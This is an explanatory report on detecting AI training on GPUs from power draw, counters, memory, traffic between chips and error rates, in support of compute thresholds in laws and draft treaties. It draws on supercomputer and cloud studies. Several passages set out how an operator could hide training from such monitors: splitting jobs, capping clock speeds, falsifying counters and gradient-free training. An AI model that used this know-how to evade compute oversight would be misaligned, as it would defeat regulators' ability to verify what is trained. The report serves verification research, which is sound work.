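# Telling AI training apart from other computation by monitoring the device

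## What the monitor is asked to do

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights to improve the network's performance. Inference runs the finished network on new inputs without changing its weights. Both usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw video games and also used for scientific simulations. Several laws and proposed treaties treat training differently from everything else a GPU can do. These rules raise the practical problem of whether someone outside the machine can tell from its power draw, its memory use or its answers to a test that it is training a network. The verifier is the person or body that must find out, and the operator is whoever runs the machine.

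### Rules that depend on the answer

Lawmakers usually measure a training run by its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The European Commission says this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies build. California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that count includes later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The heaviest duties fall on developers with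 annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 also used a 10^26 threshold and required developers to report such runs from October 2023 until the US government rescinded it in January 2025.

These are very large runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 10^26 operations would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading data-centre GPU of the time, for 90 days. (With the paper's assumption of 34 per cent utilisation and the chip's peak half-precision speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the figure is nearer 38,000.) The paper also pointed out that regulators depend largely on what companies report about themselves and have few means of detecting a violation.

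A stricter kind of rule would ban large training runs and let inference continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of this kind from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradients or by some other search method.

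The draft treaty requires operators to power off chips when its technical body cannot get enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. If the monitor could not tell inference from training, this rule would in effect stop both.

A threshold rule requires the verifier to know how much computing took place as well as what kind. Heim and colleagues call the first task compute accounting and the second workload classification. Accounting alone settles many cases, because if the number of chips multiplied by their speed and hours of use falls below the threshold, no training run on those chips can have exceeded it. Classification matters for the remaining chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) builds on the same reasoning. Its verifier sets aside facilities too small for a large run, checks what the others are doing,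 and then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

Nearly all of this concerns data centres. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that governance proposals generally do not cover consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues would exempt any group of chips with no more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly so that hobbyists do not break the rules by accident. Under fairly optimistic efficiency assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

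That exemption may not stay safe. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If it continued for five years, a model that takes 10^22 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^19, and a single H100 at the same efficiency could train it in half a day. They expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if the trend continues. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. This is one reason they also want to restrict research on algorithms.

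Extending such a rule to personal computers would change the monitor's job considerably. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Most of the remainder are not GPUs, but the number of monitored devices would still rise steeply. Their legitimate uses would include games and video editing, with long idle stretches, whereas a data centre mostly runs server jobs. The verifier would also be monitoring computers in people's homes, and O'Gara and colleagues worry about surveillance even when the mechanism is in AI chips. The two kinds of hardware are not cleanly separated either, since their report shows that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

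### Games, simulations, inference and training

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same simple operation to many numbers at once. In a game, the GPU works out where the surfaces in the scene are and what colour each pixel should be, then sends the picture to the screen, and it repeats this dozens of times a second. The load varies with the scene and the player's actions. In a scientific simulation, the numbers might be air pressures at points on a grid. The GPU applies the same physical equations to all of them to advance the simulation by one small time step, then repeats.

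During inference, the GPU multiplies the input by the weights of the network's first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and continues until it produces an output. Language models do this in two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each new token the GPU fetches the weights from memory again and does comparatively little arithmetic with them. Inference for a chatbot therefore puts two rather different loads on the GPU.

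Training begins with the same computation and adds to it. A usual training step has three phases. In the forward pass the network computes its output for a batch of examples, and the program scores how wrong that output is; the score is the loss. In the backward pass the program works back through the layers from the loss and computes a gradient for each weight, meaning the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The optimiser update then moves each weight a little way against its gradient. In the simplest version:

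new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A network with a single weight illustrates the training cycle. Its output is the weight times the input, where the weight is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 9. The forward pass gives 6. The squared-error loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, and the backward pass gives a gradient of 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update moves the weight from 2 to 2.18, and the next forward pass gives 6.54, which is closer to 9. A large training run does this for billions of weights, many thousands of times.

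The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because each layer needs two multiplications on the way back, one to find the gradients of its own weights and one to carry the error to the previous layer. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training. They argue that training takes three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens. But a verifier seldom knows how many tokens the machine processed, so nobody can work out the ratio from a meter reading alone.

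Some training changes far fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In a layer whose weights form a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 8 (the rank sets the width of the added tables) adds two thin tables with 65,536 numbers between them, about 0.4 per cent as many. The computation still runs forward and backward through the large network, but the optimiser changes only the added weights. Under the draft treaty's definition, this is still a training run.

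### Where the monitor can sit

The closest place to monitor a computation is on the chip itself. GPUs report counters, which are readings of their own state. Rahman and Tajdari record nine of them once a second, all available on Nvidia chips without slowing the work down: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over the link to the rest of the computer. The counters reveal neither the code nor the data, which matters to companies with trade secrets. However, they pass through the machine's own firmware and software before a verifier sees them.

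A current probe clamps around the power cable, so software on the machine cannot alter its readings, but the probe measures only the current the GPU draws. A meter for the whole building is easier to install and even less intrusive, but it combines the power used by every machine on the site and the cooling, so one GPU's work is a small part of the total.

The verifier can also test the machine. The operator might declare its workloads and let the verifier repeat a sample of them on trusted equipment to see whether the results match. Or the device might have to answer a challenge that it could not finish in time if it were busy with something else. A related method is proof-of-learning, in which a verifier checks a record of a training run by repeating parts of it.

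Cloud companies already collect much of the data that a monitor could get from the more distant positions. Heim and colleagues found that providers routinely record which hardware a customer rents and for how long, and that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter those billing records. Providers also commonly track power use and network traffic between machines, but they do not normally inspect a customer's code or data. The draft treaty would combine monitoring from several positions, with methods including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms inside the chips, and re-runs of declared work.

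### Who runs the machine

How far a reading can be trusted depends on the operator. The easiest case is an operator who hides nothing, such as a university laboratory that runs its jobs without considering the monitor. If a detector works in this case, then training and other work differ when nobody is trying to make them look alike.

A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company controls only the software and cannot reach the hardware or the provider's own systems. The customer can disguise a training run by making it resemble other work, but Heim and colleagues expect that this would usually reduce performance somewhat.

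An operator who owns the machine can interfere with the measurement as well as the work. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to this case only if the operator cannot switch off or alter the counters and cannot feed invented readings into the verifier's channel. They write that software cannot guarantee either condition, so the hardware would have to provide the protection. Scher and Thiergart plan for a government with large resources that wants to cheat, and they think it is "likely difficult" to classify such a government's work from non-invasive measures such as power consumption.

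Many leading AI developers own their data centres, so there is no independent cloud company that could monitor them. People with gaming computers at home also own their hardware, so the same problem of falsified counters would presumably arise there, though few home users have a government's resources.

### How to count the errors

A detector usually classifies a window, a stretch of recording often only seconds long. Suppose a verifier tests a detector on 1,000 windows and knows that 50 of them come from training. The counts below are invented.

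| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other work | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of training windows that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-training windows that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 78, or 51 per cent.

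Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. In this example it is 95.2 per cent, barely above the 95.0 per cent that a detector would achieve by never flagging anything. Such a detector would be right about all 950 windows of other work but would catch no training.

Accuracy and precision both depend on how many of the test runs are training. Rahman and Tajdari report 98.2 per cent accuracy, 97.4 per cent precision, a 98.9 per cent detection rate and a 3.1 per cent false-positive rate. But 867 of their 1,404 runs were training. At the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would fall to about 63 per cent for the mix in the table, and further where training is rarer. Heim and colleagues suspected that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice, given what could follow when a cloud company wrongly reports a customer to a regulator.

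The balance between missed training and false alarms is partly a choice, because many detectors produce a score and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a flag. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms to catch more of it, while a cloud company would prefer a higher threshold to avoid accusing legitimate customers. A detection rate is nearly meaningless without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 per cent.

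A detector's test results also depend on which data its builders used to develop it. A held-out test uses models, devices or disguises that were not used in development. If windows from one recording appear in both development and the test, the detector may do well simply because it recognises that recording. Using each run for either development or testing, but not both, removes this advantage, though the test runs may still come from familiar hardware and programs. For a verifier facing a dishonest operator, the most informative test uses a kind of disguise absent from development, because the operator can choose one that nobody has catalogued.

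## Theory: what sets training apart, and where the line blurs

A training step differs from a forward pass in several ways that a monitor might detect. It does more arithmetic, rewrites the weights, needs extra memory for the optimiser and repeats at regular intervals. If the network runs across many chips, they also have to exchange gradients. Heim and colleagues considered most of these signs from a cloud company's position and rated how hard it would be for a customer to disguise each one. Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible it would be for one government to rely on them when checking another. Both sets of ratings are based on published research and conversations with experts, not on new experiments.

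In the table below, the middle column gives the ratings of Heim and colleagues and the right-hand column those of Scher and Thiergart.

| Sign | Could a cloud customer disguise it? | Feasible between governments? |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Yes, at a substantial cost | Medium |
| How busy the chip is | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost | Medium |
| Changes to weights in memory | With difficulty, but nobody can yet collect the data | Medium |
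| Memory held for the optimiser | Not rated | Not rated |
| Many chips changing load together | Not rated | Probably cheap to disguise |
| Traffic between servers | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost | High, as a physical limit on traffic |
| Number format | Yes, at a moderate cost | Low |

### Arithmetic, power and tokens

The extra arithmetic is the basis of the energy argument that Rahman and Tajdari make. The usual estimate for a forward pass is two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on how language models search for solutions to problems, uses this estimate to compare its own computing costs. With the backward pass at twice that cost, a network with N weights needs:

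forward pass ≈ 2N operations per token

training step ≈ 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token

The optimiser update comes once per batch, not once per token, and adds little to the total.

A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token for inference and about 48 billion for training. If a monitor establishes that a GPU performed 400 trillion operations a second for an hour, or 1.44 × 10^18 in all, the operator could have trained the model on 30 million tokens or used it to read 90 million tokens of prompts. Both workloads take the same number of operations and would use roughly the same energy.

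If the operator then discloses that the GPU processed 30 million tokens, the verifier can divide the total number of operations by the token count to get 48 billion operations per token. That figure fits training with the 8-billion-weight model and inference with a 24-billion-weight model equally well. The verifier therefore needs both the token count and the size of the network, and a power meter can't measure either.

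The ratio also varies. LoRA training can skip computing gradients for the fixed weights, which reduces the total to about 4N operations per token, only twice that of inference. Other training runs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass this way raises the total to 8N. Scher and Thiergart mention this practice as a problem for compute accounting, because a run declared at 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25.

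Energy per token depends on more than arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart collected throughput figures for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. These work out to about 165 tokens per second per GPU in training, 310 when reading prompts and 60 when generating answers. Generation needs a third of the arithmetic that training does, but it took more GPU time per token because it is slowed by repeated memory access. The setups differed in size and settings, so the comparison is rough. GPUs also draw more power when reading prompts than when generating answers, so energy use will not follow GPU time exactly. Still, the difference between two phases of inference can be larger than the three-to-one ratio that is supposed to reveal training.

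A monitor without the token count can still look at how the load changes over time. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep the chip's cores about equally busy throughout, while the load from inference varies with demand and as the chip alternates between prefill and decode. Scher and Thiergart rate this sign Medium because they think an operator could hide it by accepting training that costs perhaps 20 per cent more, which a government could afford. They also rate power draw Medium, and add that nobody knows how closely it tracks the chip's real workload when the operator is trying to deceive.

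### Weights and optimiser numbers in memory

The purpose of training is to change a model's weights, so detecting those changes would provide the most direct evidence of training. During ordinary inference, the GPU loads the weights once and afterwards only reads them. Heim and colleagues say the only large structures in memory are typically the weights and the activations, the intermediate results passed from layer to layer. In principle, a monitor could therefore check whether a program writes to the region that holds the weights. They think these writes would be difficult to disguise, because a training run has to change its weights in memory to run fast. But they say that collecting the data is "not currently possible".

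This sign is promising, but nobody has built a monitor for it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take under three years, but they do not know how anyone would build the monitor or how reliable it would be. They rate this sign Medium, above number format, which they consider unreliable.

Such an instrument would also have to identify which part of memory holds the weights, since other programs write to memory constantly. A simulation overwrites its grid of numbers at every time step. A language model adds to a store of earlier tokens as it generates an answer. Weights can also change without any training, because an operator who switches from one finished model to another overwrites all of them. LoRA causes the opposite difficulty, because it trains a model without changing the original weights, so a monitor watching only those weights would miss the training.

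The optimiser's memory use is a less direct sign of training. Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to decide how far to move that weight. For the 8-billion-weight model, inference with 16-bit numbers needs 16 gigabytes for the weights. A common training arrangement needs 32 gigabytes for the weights and gradients, 64 for the two averages and 32 for a more precise copy of the weights. That comes to 128 gigabytes before counting activations, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

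A reading of total memory use will often fail to show this eightfold difference, because inference programs commonly reserve most of the GPU's free memory in advance for the store of earlier tokens. The memory can therefore look nearly full in both cases. With LoRA, the extra memory shrinks along with the number of weights that change. If the added weights are 0.4 per cent of the original 8 billion, their gradients, averages and copies take about half a gigabyte. Neither Heim and colleagues nor Scher and Thiergart list this sign. Heim and colleagues mention that researchers are working to reduce the memory that training needs, which would weaken this sign further.

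### Rhythm and traffic between chips

Training repeats the same three phases on batches of similar size, so the GPU's load rises and falls in a regular cycle. In a large run, the GPUs also wait for one another before they update the weights, so thousands of them change load at the same time. According to figures that Scher and Thiergart cite, this made the data centre's power consumption swing by tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3.1. They suspect that an operator could hide the pattern with only a small loss of performance.

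Other workloads also run in regular cycles. A simulation repeats its time step, and a game draws one frame after another. A detector therefore needs something distinctive within the cycle, which the optimiser update may provide. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that this phase made training particularly recognisable in the power draw of a single data-centre GPU. The power swings across a whole data centre don't occur on a home computer with one GPU, because that GPU has no other chips to wait for.

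Training and inference differ much more in the traffic between chips. When several groups of chips each hold a copy of the network and train on different examples, they must combine their gradients before every update. Scher and Thiergart calculate that for Llama 3.1, a group of 128 chips has to send one gradient for each of the 405 billion weights every 6.2 seconds. At 16 bits each, that is about 810 gigabytes, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, the same group only needs to receive prompts and return answers. Each token takes at most 17 bits, which is enough to number the 128,000 entries in the model's vocabulary. Even when the group does almost nothing but read prompts, this comes to 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than the gradients.

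Scher and Thiergart propose restricting traffic to exploit this difference, which is why the sign is rated High. Chips in a group would have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else, and inspectors and cameras would check the cabling. At one megabit per second, one of the speeds they suggest, the slow link could carry the tokens, but a single exchange of uncompressed gradients would take about 75 days. The operator would not have to reveal any code. The limit might also block permitted work, such as inference with images or video, and better methods of training across slow links could defeat it.

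The direction of traffic may also help distinguish training from inference. If successive groups of chips hold successive layers of a network, inference only passes data forward, while training must also send gradients back. A one-way link would therefore allow inference and obstruct training, though it would probably require custom equipment. Traffic within a single server is less informative, because both training and inference benefit from splitting the work among neighbouring chips. A training run that fits on one GPU sends no gradients to other chips, so these traffic signs would be missing on most personal computers.

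The two reports disagree about how strongly the number of chips indicates training. Heim and colleagues regard a request for tens of thousands of connected chips as strong evidence that a cloud customer intends to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart give the number of chips a Low rating, because a government that controls many data centres can divide one large job into several that look innocent.

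### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter formats are faster but less precise. Traditional scientific simulations often use 64 bits because small errors build up over many time steps. Neural networks tolerate much shorter formats. Training has often used somewhat longer numbers than inference because an update may change a weight so slightly that a short format would round the change away.

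Heim and colleagues think that counting operations in each number format would help to separate AI from most scientific computing, and possibly from games. The count would also directly measure how much arithmetic a job had used. Scher and Thiergart expect that the format will not separate training from inference. Developers have already trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, a format also common in inference. The two judgements are compatible, because a short number format is some evidence that a GPU is running a neural network but little evidence of whether the network is learning.

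O'Gara and colleagues, writing a few months after Scher and Thiergart, still listed the choice of metrics for classifying AI work as an open research question. Part of the difficulty is that the signs change with the technology. Heim and colleagues warn that new network designs, training methods and chips will all alter them, so a verifier would have to keep updating any classifier even if every operator were honest.

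### Learning without a backward pass

Several of the signs of training depend on gradients, but some methods train a network without them, using only forward passes. Broadly, these methods compare how well slightly different versions of the network perform and shift the weights toward the better ones. On a single device, their arithmetic and memory use can look very much like inference.

A backward pass gives a gradient for every weight at once, whereas comparing two versions of a network gives only one number, the difference in their performance. Training by comparison therefore generally needs many more passes for a network with billions of weights to learn the same thing. This disadvantage is largest when a developer trains a model from scratch and smaller when a finished model needs only a modest adjustment.

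The draft treaty's definition of a training run already covers such methods, but a monitor that recognises only backward passes would miss them, so their high cost would have to serve as the deterrent. That may not deter everyone. In a related discussion of attempts to remove a model's safeguards, Scher and Thiergart say a verifier must consider governments willing to spend more than the original training cost if they could do so in secret.

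### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning, a common form of training, already spends most of its time on inference. A language model generates many answers, called rollouts, to a problem. A program or another model scores them, and an optimiser update then makes the better answers more likely. Because the update changes the model, it must generate new rollouts for the next step.

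The share of time spent on rollouts, in which the model generates answers, depends heavily on the length of those answers. *History Rhymes* (2025), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, reports that rollouts took 84 per cent of the time for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and over 95 per cent when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower shares in a smaller experiment, 49 per cent for its standard workload and 58 per cent for one with longer chains of reasoning. The share also varies with model size, how long scoring takes and how the software organises the work.

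One training step in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* took about 413 seconds. Generating answers took 300 seconds, judging them 85, and producing the short ideas that guided the answers 18. The weight update took about 10 seconds. If one GPU did all of this, a random five-second recording would miss the update more than 95 per cent of the time.

Often no single GPU does every part of a training run. For the largest model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers used 20 servers for rollouts and 8 for the updates, and the update servers spent three-quarters of their time waiting for data. The developers estimate that inference used about five times as much GPU capacity as training did, and about 14 times as much in another run. The rollout servers computed no gradients, so a detector on any of them could correctly report only inference, even though they were part of a training run.

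Those servers do receive new weights during the run, so a monitor that watched for changes to weights in memory might flag a rollout server even though another machine had computed them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* notes that rollouts use the same software as a deployed chatbot but are "not ordinary serving", and the differences may offer further clues. In the simplest arrangement, the whole batch must finish before the update can begin, so GPUs fall idle while the longest answers are completed. A public chatbot receives new questions all the time and should show fewer such gaps. But an operator generating a large batch of text for another purpose might produce the same pattern, and newer systems overlap the phases to avoid this idle time.

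Generation makes up a smaller share of a reinforcement learning run when measured in operations instead of hours. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, so in a run that trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. Discarded answers and separate judging models would raise that share. Generation still takes most of the time because producing tokens one at a time uses the chip inefficiently. A verifier who counts chip-hours could therefore describe the same run very differently from one who counts FLOP.

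### Phones, games and simulations

Some small-scale training happens on ordinary devices, often without the user noticing. Phones, for example, have trained small keyboard models to predict the next word. Training a model with a million weights on a million tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 operations, less than a billionth of the 10^22 at which monitoring begins under the draft treaty. Owners of gaming GPUs also use LoRA to adapt image generators to a particular style, and these runs would usually be far too small for the treaty to restrict.

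Games can train neural networks too. A game may draw realistic light by tracing rays as they bounce around a scene, but following every bounce takes a lot of computation. NVIDIA's Neural Radiance Cache cuts the paths short and uses a small neural network to estimate the remaining light. The network trains during play, on the scenes the player visits. NVIDIA includes the technique in every modification made with RTX Remix, its tool for updating the graphics of older games.

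The network has to be tiny for this to work. NVIDIA says it could train during play and answer more than a billion lighting queries a second on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU. A player who turns on this feature is therefore training a neural network in the technical sense. The training is probably only a small part of the GPU's load in each frame, so a detector built on data-centre chips might miss it, though that is an inference. A detector sensitive enough to detect it would be correct to label it as training, even though no proposed rule is meant to cover it.

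Simulations can resemble training without involving a neural network. An engineer who wants to reduce the drag on a wing can simulate the airflow, then work backward through the calculation to find how each small change in the wing's shape would affect the drag. Weather forecasters use a similar procedure to adjust a forecast's starting conditions until they fit the observations. These are called adjoint methods, and mathematically they do the same thing as a backward pass. The program may then make a small change to the wing or the weather estimate and repeat the cycle, much as an optimiser does with a network's weights.

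This similarity is one reason it would be hard to build a chip that blocks training. Scher and Thiergart consider blocking the backward pass directly and rate the idea Low, with a development time of two to 15 years. They say it may be impossible because the operations involved are mathematically similar to others the chip must allow.

The hardware no longer clearly separates the two fields either. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes modern GPUs as optimised for the large matrix calculations used in both deep learning and scientific computing. Some scientific programs also build a 64-bit result out of several calculations in shorter number formats, to use the fast units designed for AI. The number format would no longer distinguish those programs from a neural network, which weakens the one use that Heim and colleagues saw for it.

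### A definition that a monitor could apply

Defining training by what one device does to a network's weights would cover too much on home computers and leave out relevant work in data centres. A monitor that flagged every computation that improves weights would flag the phone keyboard and the game, but it would miss the Olmo rollout servers, which contributed far more to a large model.

A minimum size deals with the first problem. European guidelines already set one of this kind. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, they treat training compute as a combined measure of model size and dataset size, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. At 6N operations per token, a model with a billion weights would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate this because it knows the number of weights and tokens,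 but a monitor sees only how hard the chip worked and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the training it could have done.

For a single device, that upper limit may be enough. At the efficiency assumed for the draft treaty, one H100 would take about 117 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. A monitor could therefore look for weight updates that continue for days or weeks at high load, and ignore a few minutes of training in a game or photo program. The rule would still need a way to add up the work of many small devices used together.

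For reinforcement learning, the definition of training needs to cover the whole run. The verifier would count all the computation that produces weight updates, along with the inference that supplies data for them, wherever it takes place. Power draw and counters on one GPU cannot show where its output goes, so the verifier would also need records of traffic between machines or a declaration from the operator that someone can check. The monitor on the device would only report whether that GPU repeatedly computes changes to a network's weights. A GPU with a negative report could still have been generating data for a training run elsewhere.

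## Observation: logs from supercomputers, clouds and mining detectors

Supercomputer centres and cloud companies have recorded the power draw and activity of their machines for years, mostly to save energy or find faults. The people using those machines had no reason to disguise their work, so the records can show whether training leaves a recognisable trace when nobody tries to remove it. But measuring a detector's accuracy requires knowing what each job was, and ordinary logs often omit that. A supercomputer's log may contain only a program's file name, which can be as uninformative as "a.out". Researchers have therefore usually run their own programs on working machines and recorded those runs.

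### Recognising supercomputer jobs by their power

Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert measured the electric current feeding a rack of 36 servers in everyday use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes this early experiment. They wanted to help supercomputer centres catch misuse, such as a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation machine.

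Their sensor recorded 120 readings a second. They ran 12 benchmark programs that imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each, and dropped two that finished too quickly. They built a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and gave it eight seconds of current readings at a time. When only one program was running on the rack, the classifier recognised three of the ten perfectly. It also found every run of a sorting program, but only 17 per cent of its detections of that program were correct, because it gave the same label to stretches of most other programs. It recognised another program only 3 per cent of the time, often confusing it with one whose current stayed nearly constant.

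Copos and Peisert imitated a busier rack by adding recordings together, since the currents of separate servers add up. Precision generally fell faster than the detection rate, so a busy rack produced more false alarms than missed programs. Both measures were still about 93 per cent for one demanding program when it was combined with ten others.

None of the programs was a neural network, and the classifier could recognise only programs it had already seen. Copos and Peisert thought this limit acceptable because in many supercomputer centres between 10 and 50 applications account for 60 to 80 per cent of the work. There is no such short list for home computers. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues continued this line of research in 2021 by using power signatures to classify supercomputer workloads, and in 2024 Karimi and colleagues profiled the power use of jobs on a machine of the largest class.

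### The MIT Supercloud challenge

Neural networks became part of this research with a public competition based on logs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The GPU part of the cluster had 224 servers with two Nvidia V100s each. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released more than two terabytes of logs, of which only about two gigabytes were labelled. They produced the labelled part by running 3,430 jobs with known networks.

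Competitors received about a minute of recording from each GPU, with seven readings taken nine times a second: how busy the processor and memory were, free and used memory, two temperatures and power draw. They had to identify which of 26 network designs the GPU was running. Some designs were closely related, such as versions of one image-recognition network with different numbers of layers. The best of the organisers' own classifiers, another random forest, was right 93.0 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common design would have been right about 7 per cent of the time, if each job counted once.

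That score came from the middle minute of each job. The best result was 83.2 per cent on the first minute and about 91 per cent on a randomly chosen minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data. A monitor that takes only short samples would therefore work better if it skipped the start of each job.

The scores may also be somewhat too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced about 18,000 recordings. Nearly identical recordings from one job may have ended up in both the development and test data.

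The larger limitation is that every labelled job was a training run. The challenge therefore tested whether a classifier could tell one kind of training from another, and included no inference, games or simulations that it could mistake for training. The MIT data cannot show that a monitor can separate machine learning from other computing when nobody disguises the work, although Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge, together with a 2025 study by Weakley and colleagues, as evidence for this. The data do show that a GPU's counters reveal a lot about the network it is training. This is a privacy risk, because counters that reveal neither code nor data may still reveal the design of a company's model.

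### Training and inference at Microsoft

The most direct comparison of training with inference in everyday use comes from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) compared clusters training large language models with clusters answering users' requests, to find out how many more servers a data centre could hold without exceeding its power supply. They measured whole rows of server racks every two seconds.

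| | Training clusters | Inference clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power, as a share of the power provided | 97% | 79% |
| Largest jump within two seconds, as a share of the power provided | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern over time | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |

Experiments on individual eight-GPU servers, with ten readings a second, help explain the difference. During training, power dipped briefly between the forward and backward passes and fell further at the end of each step, when the GPUs waited for one another. For one small language model, a step took about a second, and power fell to 75 per cent of the GPU's rated maximum at the end. For two larger models, it fell to 50 and 20 per cent. During inference, power spiked briefly while the model processed the prompt, then stayed at a lower level for longer while it generated the answer.

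The spikes often reached or exceeded the rated maximum, as training did, so peak power would not distinguish inference from training on a single server. The difference appears when many servers are measured together, because the power draw of GPUs in one training run rises and falls in step, whereas users send prompts at different moments and the spikes mostly cancel out. On a home computer with a single GPU, even the dips at the end of each training step would probably be shallower, though Patel and colleagues did not test this.

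The production figures also come from one kind of inference, an interactive service whose load followed its users' day. The comparison includes no scientific simulations, and no jobs such as processing a large archive overnight, which might keep GPUs busy at a steady level. Patel and colleagues built no classifier and so reported no error rate. An earlier version of the study, *POLCA* (2023), reported that training peaked at about 90 per cent of the power provided and inference at about 80 per cent. The gap grew from about ten percentage points to eighteen in the later version, so a cut-off based on one set of measurements might not suit another.

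The swings could also shrink without anyone trying to hide them. They strain the electricity supply, and Patel and colleagues discuss several ways for data centres to reduce them. For two of the models they trained, limiting the GPUs' clock speed cut peak power by 22 per cent and slowed training by about 10 per cent. An operator might accept slower training to fit more servers into a building.

A cloud company would also get worse readings from a customer's GPUs than the researchers did. The researchers took their rapid readings with software inside the rented machine, which the customer controls. From outside, Azure could read an individual GPU at most once every five seconds, over connections the study describes as slow and unreliable. At that rate, the monitor would miss most of the dips in a training step that lasts one second.

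### Newer records

Most of the more recent studies of working systems don't try to distinguish training from other computation. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a public Azure dataset of more than 44 million inference requests over nine days. The dataset shows when users sent requests but not how the GPUs' power draw changed in response. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) describes how GPUs in a working system are used, based on monitoring records.

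*INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) detects faults rather than training, but it indicates the error rates that a detector can achieve on real records. In a test on 79 days of data, with 29 failures recorded by operators and 140 faults introduced by the researchers, about 91 per cent of its alerts were correct and it found 82 per cent of the faults. It achieved this by comparing unusual readings with the job then running and with the behaviour of similar machines. In one case, it was able to attribute a burst of power on a GPU server to the job. A verifier who does not trust the operator would first have to establish what the job was.

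*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of hardware monitoring, concluded that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations. It also found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power. Rahman and Tajdari have since reported a false-positive rate for a classifier that combines power with eight other counters, but they ran the test jobs themselves.

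### Hidden cryptocurrency mining

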